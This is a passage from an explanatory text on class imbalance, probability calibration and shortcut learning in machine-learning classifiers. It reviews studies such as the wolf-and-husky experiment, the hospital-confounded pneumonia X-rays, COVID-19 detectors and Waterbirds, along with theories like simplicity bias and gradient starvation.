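ROC area improved in one case, when undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. But the model's precision-recall area fell from 0.22 to 0.19, which suggests that the ranking got worse near the top. Its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues note that they did not try milder ratios such as 1:4, which might distort the probabilities less.

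Studies disagree on whether oversampling worsens calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature and found 14 studies that measured calibration with and without oversampling. Nine reported worse calibration after oversampling, four reported no harm and one had mixed results.

### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

Recalibration fits a second, simple model that turns a classifier's outputs into better probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Researchers disagree about how well recalibration works after resampling.

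Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, finds that it removes the damage. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting models on five data sets and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency across ten bins of predictions.

| Training method | Calibration error | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
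|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.606 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.609 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.612 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.610 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.585 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.593 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 | 0.580 |

Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration could not always correct the overestimated risks. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues had more success with logistic regression. Adjusting only the intercept brought the average prediction close to the true prevalence in all but one situation, where undersampling left about 25 ill and 25 healthy people to train a model with 24 features.

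Liu's results are limited evidence that recalibration repairs the calibration error caused by resampling. Of the conditions in the table, Liu recalibrated only the models trained with SMOTE, which had raised calibration error by just 0.009, and not those trained with undersampling, which had produced the large error. Liu also didn't recalibrate the model trained without resampling, so the improvement from 0.052 to 0.021 may come largely from correcting errors that tree ensembles make even without resampling. SMOTE's small advantage in ranking disappeared after recalibration, partly because Liu set aside 30% of the training data to fit the recalibration.

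On the most imbalanced data set, where the common class was 70 times as large as the rare one, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small number of training examples left, about 50, because another balanced sample of that size gave an error of 0.397. But a balanced sample of 50 is also an undersampled data set, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the small sample from the effect of the changed class ratio.

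Recalibrating a model by adjusting its intercept corrects for a changed class ratio. Platt scaling can also correct probabilities that are too extreme, a problem that van den Goorbergh and colleagues saw after SMOTE. Neither method can help if the model gives the same score to two people whose true risks differ, because any method that maps scores to probabilities will give both people the same probability. A model trained on 50 people may make this error for many pairs.

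SMOTE changes what the ill class looks like, which violates the assumption behind the formula for a changed class ratio. Liu reports that the formula corrects the effect of undersampling but not of SMOTE. For the boosted-tree models of Andersen and colleagues, at a prevalence of 4%, the formula gives an expected calibration intercept of −3.18 after balancing. The measured value was −3.42 after undersampling and −3.27 after oversampling, but only −1.81 after SMOTE. Applying the formula to the SMOTE model would have made the predicted odds about four times too low. If SMOTE generally shifts tree ensembles less than full balancing would, that could also be why a tuned threshold beat SMOTE in G-mean.

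Recalibrating on fresh data with the true class ratio is therefore safer after SMOTE. But as van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue, resampling and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if resampling improved the ranking.

### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling the whole data set before setting aside test data can also make test results meaningless. Suppose someone copies each of the 100 ill people until there are 99 of each and then puts a random 20% of all the records in the test set. Every ill person in the test set will have about 79 copies in the training set. A model that memorizes the ill people it has seen and calls everyone else healthy will get a nearly perfect score, even if the features are random numbers, but it would miss every new ill person in real use.

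SMOTE causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If the 50-year-old patient from the earlier example goes into the test set and the artificial 53-year-old into the training set, the model is trained on a blend of the test patient and a neighbour. The remedy is to split the data first and resample only the training part, repeating this in every round of cross-validation.

Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) found more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect scores for predicting preterm birth, but the scores fell sharply when the data were split before oversampling. To check how common it is to resample before splitting, Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem. Of the 110 they could read in full, 46 resampled before splitting, 41 resampled only the training data and 23 did not report which they did. After adjusting for the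 number of papers published in each period, they estimate that 37% of applications make this error (95% interval 25.6% to 48.4%).

A related mistake is testing on rebalanced data, which 46 of the 110 papers did. This inflates precision, as in the earlier screening example, even if no information leaks from the test set.

### Rare classes in deep networks

Most of this evidence comes from two-class tabular data. Images with many rare classes need separate tests, although the threshold matters there too. Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022), in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, trained networks to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, with as few as one abnormal image for every five normal ones. Recalibrating the outputs significantly improved classification at the 50%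 threshold, but made no significant difference when they chose the threshold from the precision-recall curve.

With many classes there is no single threshold to move, but logit adjustment does the equivalent. A network computes a score, or logit, $z_y(x)$ for each class $y$ and converts these scores into probabilities. Menon and colleagues (2021) subtract the logarithm of each class's share of the training data, $\pi_y$, before choosing the class with the highest score:

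$$\hat{y} = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\;\big[z_y(x) - \tau \ln \pi_y\big].$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\tau = 1$, the correction is equivalent to dividing each predicted probability by the class's share of the training data. Suppose one species makes up 50% of the training photographs and another 0.1%, and the network gives a photograph a 60% probability of showing the first and 1% of showing the second. Dividing by the shares gives 1.2 and 10, so the adjusted classifier ranks the rare species above the common one.

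If the deployment distribution matches the training data, the common species is still 60 times as likely as the rare one for this photograph. Logit adjustment therefore lowers overall accuracy to raise average per-class accuracy. It suits a survey in which finding rare species matters as much as counting common ones. Because it relies on the network's probabilities, it may not change the prediction when the network confidently mistakes a rare animal for a common one.

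The correction can also be applied during training by adding $\tau \ln \pi_y$ to each score inside the loss. The network must then give a rare class a higher score to reach the same loss. After training, it predicts from its unadjusted scores.

Cao and colleagues (2019) instead require a larger margin for rare classes, so that the score of the correct class must exceed the others by more. They make the margin of a class with $n$ examples proportional to $n^{-1/4}$. This follows from a theoretical bound on the error of two classes that is roughly proportional to

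$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}},$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the margins. Widening one margin narrows the other by the same amount, and the sum is smallest when $\gamma_1/\gamma_2 = (n_2/n_1)^{1/4}$. A species with 10 photographs should thus get a margin 4.7 times as wide as one with 5,000. Under cross-entropy, demanding a higher score acts much like a class weight once the network fits its examples, so the effect can fade in the same way unless something keeps the scores from growing.

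Kang and colleagues (2020) separate learning features from learning the decision rule. They first train the whole network on the original, unbalanced images, then keep its features and retrain only the last layer, the classifier, on samples in which every class is equally common. Intharah and colleagues report that this worked better than rebalancing from the start. One plausible reason is that balanced sampling from the start would show the network the same 10 photographs of a rare species as often, in total, as 5,000 photographs of a common one, which encourages it to memorize the 10.

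Fewer independent studies compare these remedies than compare remedies for tabular data. Intharah and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2021), who found that combining common techniques, including reweighting, resampling and two-stage training, sometimes lowered accuracy. They also cite Zhong and colleagues (2021), who found that networks trained on long-tailed data were more overconfident than those trained on balanced data, even after two-stage rebalancing.

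## The wolf-and-husky experiment and other documented shortcuts

Balancing the classes does not remove a spurious feature. In the first worked example, ERM selected the snow rule even though wolves and huskies were equally common. The example's theme comes from a real experiment that people often describe incorrectly.

### The wolf-and-husky experiment

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to a prediction. To test whether these highlights help people notice a shortcut, they built one into a classifier by training it on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Because the set contained no wolves without snow and no huskies on snow, no weighting of the photographs could have shown that snow was irrelevant.

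The classifier was a logistic regression whose inputs came from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained on other photographs. Early layers mostly respond to colours, edges and textures, which probably made a bright background easier to learn than an animal's shape. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

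The researchers then showed ten of the predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, classified as a husky, and a husky on snow, classified as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They saw the same ten photographs with LIME's highlights and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

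| | Before the highlights | After the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than half of the students at first missed a cue that accounted for all ten predictions. The highlights seem to have helped most of them, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without highlights, so the second look may explain part of the change. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was small.

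Ribeiro and colleagues made their wolf-and-husky classifier rely on a shortcut on purpose. They write, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally," although the common retelling is that researchers tried to build a wolf detector and found they had built a snow detector. The experiment is evidence about how people judge a classifier with a shortcut, but it can't show how often shortcuts arise by accident. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions wolves and huskies alongside accidental cases and describes such classifiers as performing well on their test sets, but Ribeiro and colleagues give no test accuracy for theirs.

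### A text classifier that learned message headers

The same paper reports an unplanned shortcut in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. A common task with this data set is to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to do this from the words in each message, and it classified 94.0% of the test messages correctly. LIME then highlighted words such as "Posting," "Host" and "Re," which have nothing to do with either subject.

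"Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the two classes were equally large, a rule that labeled messages containing the word as atheism and all others as Christianity would be right about 72% of the time. It would correctly label the 21.8% of messages that contain the word and concern atheism, and the 49.8% that lack it and concern Christianity. On texts without message headers, the same rule would be no better than guessing.

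To estimate how well the classifier would work elsewhere, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second version after removing many of the words they did not expect to generalize.

| | Newsgroup test set | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by their newsgroup scores would pick the one that scored almost 12 percentage points lower on the web pages.

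Headers don't account for all of the original classifier's fall from 94.0% to 57.3%, since the cleaned version also lost almost 20 points. Some spurious words probably remained. For example, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters even without headers. Web pages also differ from discussion messages in style and content, which would make them harder for almost any classifier trained on messages.

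Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had published classifiers for this task that would not generalize, and that participants in an earlier study had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes without noticing the problem. Once they could see which words mattered, crowd workers with no training in machine learning marked words for deletion in three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total. The resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages.

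### Horses with a source tag

Researchers often call a model that relies on an unintended cue a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse who became famous around 1900 for apparently being able to count and understand speech. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was actually responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

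In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarizing an image, and the other was a deep neural network. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses, trains and cars.

The researchers computed heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap centred on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's centred on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, but photographs in other categories rarely did. The organizers had collected the images automatically from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where pictures of horses often carried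 a copyright mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, neither the organizers nor the participants noticed this for many years.

A heatmap can only suggest which cue a classifier uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but left the network's prediction almost unchanged. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse."

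The researchers' prediction that this classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world seems too strong. If only a fifth of horse photographs have a tag, the classifier must have recognized many of the others without it to be so accurate. When the researchers sorted its heatmaps for horses with SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps automatically, they found four strategies. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The third relied on the horse and rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. Because the classifier also had strategies that didn't use the tag, the shortcut is harder to notice from accuracy alone.

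The neural network ignored the tag but used a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of other images. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network used it to recognize them. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only after SpRAy revealed unusually distinct groups for aeroplanes. The spurious feature came from their own preparation of the images, so a better collection of photographs would not have removed it.

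### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

In medicine, the source of an image can be a spurious feature. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained networks on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, separately and together, and measured the area under the ROC curve on new patients.

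| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set. But on each hospital's patients separately, it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Its high score came from comparisons between patients of different hospitals.

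In the combined test set, about 92% of the patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. The ROC area is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has pneumonia and one who doesn't, that are ranked correctly. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would get 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the rule ranks them equally. Ties count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and measured 0.861.

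By the same arithmetic, the network must have ranked a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia above an NIH patient without it in about 98% or more of such pairs to reach an area of 0.931 overall, given areas of 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals. It was far less accurate at ranking two patients from the same hospital.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the researchers drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every sample had an overall prevalence of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

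| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | ROC area, both hospitals | ROC area, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on test data from the training hospitals, but its Indiana scores showed no such gain. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease. The Indiana scores are less certain than the others because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, which gives each score a margin of error of about 0.08 to 0.1. The data are too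 few to establish that the shortcut made the network worse in Indiana, rather than only inflating its score at the training hospitals. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana.

A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps from this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Retellings sometimes attribute this finding to the pneumonia network instead. The researchers also divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

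Training on images from one hospital doesn't remove the risk. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. The disease labels were also not fully comparable between hospitals, because Mount Sinai used a looser standard than the other two and counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

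Zech and colleagues describe another shortcut that testing at new hospitals might not expose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A classifier that detected tubes could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, yet miss newly arrived patients, who have no tube yet and are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 and the source of the data

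Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative cases from different places. They reproduced this design, taking positive cases from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative cases from 112,120 X-rays taken at the NIH. Almost any difference between the two sources then matches the diagnosis, which they call near worst-case confounding. The ordinary way of assembling data on a new disease had produced the same pattern that Ribeiro and colleagues created on purpose with wolves and snow.

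DeGrave and colleagues built a second data set from X-rays taken in and around Valencia in Spain, expecting it to contain fewer spurious correlations. Networks trained on either data set had ROC areas above 0.99 on held-out images from the same data set, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other. Since random guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing. The researchers' department at the University of Washington described this as accuracy falling by half (Allen School, 2021), but ROC area and accuracy are different measures.

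The researchers checked other possible reasons for the drop. Simpler models had the same drop, so the size of the network did not explain it. Many of the positive X-rays in the first data set came from publications, which tend to show clear cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose X-rays might look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

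The researchers looked for the cues with heatmaps and generative networks. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers trained the generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is real evidence of the disease, but also altered the markers and the borders of the images.

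Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the left-right markers of one positive and one negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's odds fell sharply, but its probability only fell from over 99.99% to about 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds by more than the marker had, and only four raised the negative image's odds by more. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds several hundred times, though the probability stayed below 1%. The networks responded to these cues, but a strong response did not always change the diagnosis.

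Some shortcuts also worked on the other data set. In both, networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative cases in similar ways. A good score at a new hospital can therefore still depend partly on shortcuts. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that worked on both data sets.

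Other studies support the main finding. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, used richer data and also found that models had high accuracy on sources seen in training and poor accuracy on others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 data sets with models that each look for one suspicious property. In COVIDx, an early public data set assembled by computer scientists, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three, curated by medical professionals, had no such differences.

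One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive cases for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish data. Both results can be right, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative cases from a different repository, and a detector for sharpness or contrast would miss differences in how patients were positioned. Curating one source carefully is of limited use if someone later combines it with another.

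These shortcuts may have done little direct harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models was probably rare or nonexistent, since hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. The larger harm was wasted effort. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review that found no clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. It adds that more data do not necessarily help.

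The same fault appears outside COVID-19 research. DeGrave and colleagues cite earlier work on tuberculosis and skin lesions that combined data from different sources when the source was correlated with the disease.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Backgrounds can mislead a classifier even when no photographer has chosen them. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures automatically when an animal passes. Their data set has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and covers 15 kinds of animal. They trained networks on images from ten locations, then tested them on images taken at the same locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. They used the remaining location to decide when to stop training.

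| Error rate | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cropped out of the image | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, best image of each sequence | 5.5% | 12.1% |

In every row, the error rate at new locations was more than double the rate at known ones. In the last row, a sequence of images counts as correct if the network classified any of them correctly, which is a more lenient standard than a real user could apply.

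Cropping removed most of the background and halved the errors at new locations, but the relative increase in error rate from known to new locations did not shrink. So the scenery around the animal can't be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera angle and the vegetation visible inside the crop also differ between locations. The mix of species was similar at known and new locations, which makes label shift an unlikely cause.

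Beery and colleagues did not test which cues their networks used, so these figures show that recognition fails in new places but do not prove that a particular shortcut was the cause. In the paper's most memorable illustration, a commercial image tagger recognized a cow on a pasture but did not tag the cow in either of two beach photographs. These three photographs were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often the tagger made such mistakes.

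Researchers still use the data. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines it with camera-trap images from the Serengeti to study how well models transfer between continents.

### Negation words in language inference

People who write examples for a data set can also introduce shortcuts. Natural language inference is the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the training examples for this task. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), cited by Sagawa and colleagues, found that the words "nobody," "no," "never" and "nothing" were strongly correlated with contradiction in such data.

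A plausible reason is that negating a sentence is the quickest way to contradict it. Given "A man is playing a guitar," a worker might write "Nobody is playing a guitar." But "The shop closes every Sunday" implies "The shop is never open on Sundays," even though the second sentence contains a negation. In MultiNLI, a large data set for this task, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples (0.7%) have a second sentence that contains a negation and follows from the first.

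A model should not simply ignore the word "never", just as it should not ignore "not" in a film review, so reliance on "never" as a shortcut is harder to test for than reliance on a copyright tag.

### Test sets with a known spurious feature

In the accidental cases, nobody had recorded the spurious feature in advance, so nobody could measure accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore created or relabelled data sets in which the spurious feature of every example is known. For Waterbirds, they combined birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs with backgrounds from the Places photographs, putting most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Their other image task used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature.

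| | Training images | Smallest group | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
| CelebA hair colour | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% |

Waterbirds and CelebA complement each other. In Waterbirds, the researchers controlled how strongly the background correlates with the label, but the images are artificial. CelebA contains ordinary photographs in which hair colour and gender were already correlated. Its smallest group has about 25 times as many images as the smallest group in Waterbirds, yet standard training produced lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

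A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on waterbirds on land. Standard training reached 60.0% on the worst group in the Waterbirds dataset, so the network must have combined the background shortcut with real evidence from the birds, as happened with the horse photographs.

These results depend on how long the network trains and how strongly it is regularized. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with a strong L2 penalty and with early stopping, both of which prevent a network from fitting every training example.

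| ERM with | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

When a network cannot fit all its training data, ERM fits the smallest groups worst, just as it does rare classes. On Waterbirds with early stopping, accuracy on the worst group was 7.1% even on the training images, a failure that barely affects average accuracy. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised average accuracy by one point but lowered worst-group accuracy by more than three, so a researcher who compared only averages would have chosen the worse model for that group. Early stopping and the strong penalty are useful with group DRO, a training method that minimizes the worst group's loss instead of the average loss.

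## Why training favours spurious features

In most of these cases, the training data also contained the evidence the classifier was supposed to use, such as the horse in the photograph or the opacity in the lungs, but the trained models relied on something else. The simplest reason is that a feature that predicts the label in the sample can lower the loss, even if a better feature is available.

### How a spurious feature lowers the loss

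Suppose shape indicates the right species in 95% of the 1,000 photographs and snow does so in 90%, and the two cues err independently within each species. A model that uses shape alone can achieve an average cross-entropy of 0.20 at best. Adding snow lowers this to 0.12, because the model can be more confident when the cues agree and more cautious when they conflict. ERM therefore selects the model that uses both.

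Where snow and species are unrelated, that model's loss is 0.34. Its accuracy is still 95%, because shape is the stronger cue and the prediction follows it whenever the two conflict, but its probabilities are badly calibrated.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that some reliance on a spurious feature can improve performance even when the label depends only on core features and noise. They study ridge regression, a linear model trained with an L2 penalty. To measure reliance, they give the model an input with the background of one image and the core features of another, such as a truck in front of a boat's blue background. They calculate the covariance between the model's output and the label of the image that supplied the background. A positive covariance means the background influences the output.

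This covariance is zero on average when there is no penalty and there are more examples than features. A simple case shows how a penalty changes that. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the label equals the core feature plus noise. With plenty of data and no penalty, the model gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the weights are 0.81 and 0.14. The penalty shrinks the core weight, and the spurious feature recovers part of the lost signal while adding very little to the penalty, because its weight is small and the penalty squares it.

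Practitioners use such penalties because they reduce overfitting. Bombari and Mondelli prove, under some assumptions about the data, that the best penalty for new data from the same source lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature and would rely on it more if the penalty were larger. Someone who tunes the penalty on held-out data will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

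The benefit disappears if core and spurious features vary independently in deployment. If $C$ is the covariance, and outputs and labels have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared error in deployment is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-C^2}$, which is 0.4 when $C = 0.6$.

### Preference for simple features

This explanation works when the spurious feature adds information. But the core feature is often enough by itself, as when an animal's shape identifies its species. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found that networks can rely on a simple feature even then.

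One way to measure a feature's simplicity is to count how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. If all wolves score above zero on some scale and all huskies score below, one piece is enough. If the species alternate in five bands along the scale, the boundary needs four.

In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. When the digits were shuffled between images, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect, even on the networks' output scores. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

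The preference for simple features can also lower accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. Shah and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and 49 complex ones that were always right. The networks used only the simple feature and were about 95% accurate on test data. They fitted 98% to 100% of the training examples, so they had probably memorized most of those where the simple feature was wrong. When trained without the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy on test data.

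It is less clear how far this applies to real images. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that spurious features tend to be simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the earlier evidence came from partly synthetic data, where features are easier to define. The paper defines the bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. On natural images the effect is often weaker, since networks can learn core features even when they also rely on spurious ones, as the Waterbirds network did.

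Bombari and Mondelli tested a different idea of simplicity on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks. They treated a background as simple if most of its variation follows a few patterns, as with a uniformly blue sea. When they processed the backgrounds to spread the variation more evenly, their models relied less on the backgrounds, but the loss on data from the same source rose. These were linear and random-features models, not deep networks.

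### Gradient starvation

A network may learn one feature first because it is simple, and gradient starvation can explain why it may then never learn another. With cross-entropy loss, as in the ten-species example, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct label. Once one feature makes the model confident and correct, little gradient is left for learning the others.

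Suppose shape always indicates the right species, with a value of +1 for wolves and −1 for huskies. At the start of training, the network assigns each species a 50% probability in all 1,000 photographs, so the total push on the weight for shape is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. If snow also matched the species in every photograph, and the network had learned from it to assign the correct label a 99% probability, the push on the weight for shape would be only 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

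Photographs in which snow doesn't match the species preserve some of the push towards shape. In the original table, snow matches the species in 900 of the 1,000 photographs, and the other 100 are exceptions. A network that has learned this pattern gives the correct label a probability of 90% in the 900 matching photographs and 10% in the exceptions. The push towards shape is then 900 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.9 = 180, and half of it comes from the exceptions. But a large network can also lower its loss on the exceptions by memorizing them.

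*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which features that appear in most examples slow the learning of features that appear in fewer. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features of different strength. For a simplified network with two coupled features, it proves that strengthening the dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to the other. The paper compares this to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, it has no loss left to reduce, so further training does not teach it chess.

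The paper demonstrates the effect with a small network and two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal direction. Longer training, dropout and weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, did not change this.

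If excessive confidence keeps a network from learning other features, a penalty on large outputs should help it learn them. One test of this used coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and a quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%. The penalized network still used colour, but it had also learned enough about shape to classify digits correctly in many cases where colour was misleading.

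This is good evidence that the training data contained usable information that standard training neglected. It is weaker evidence that starvation was the only cause, because colour predicted the noisy training labels better than shape did. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test images, so the 68.4% may be too optimistic for real use.

### Geometric and statistical skews

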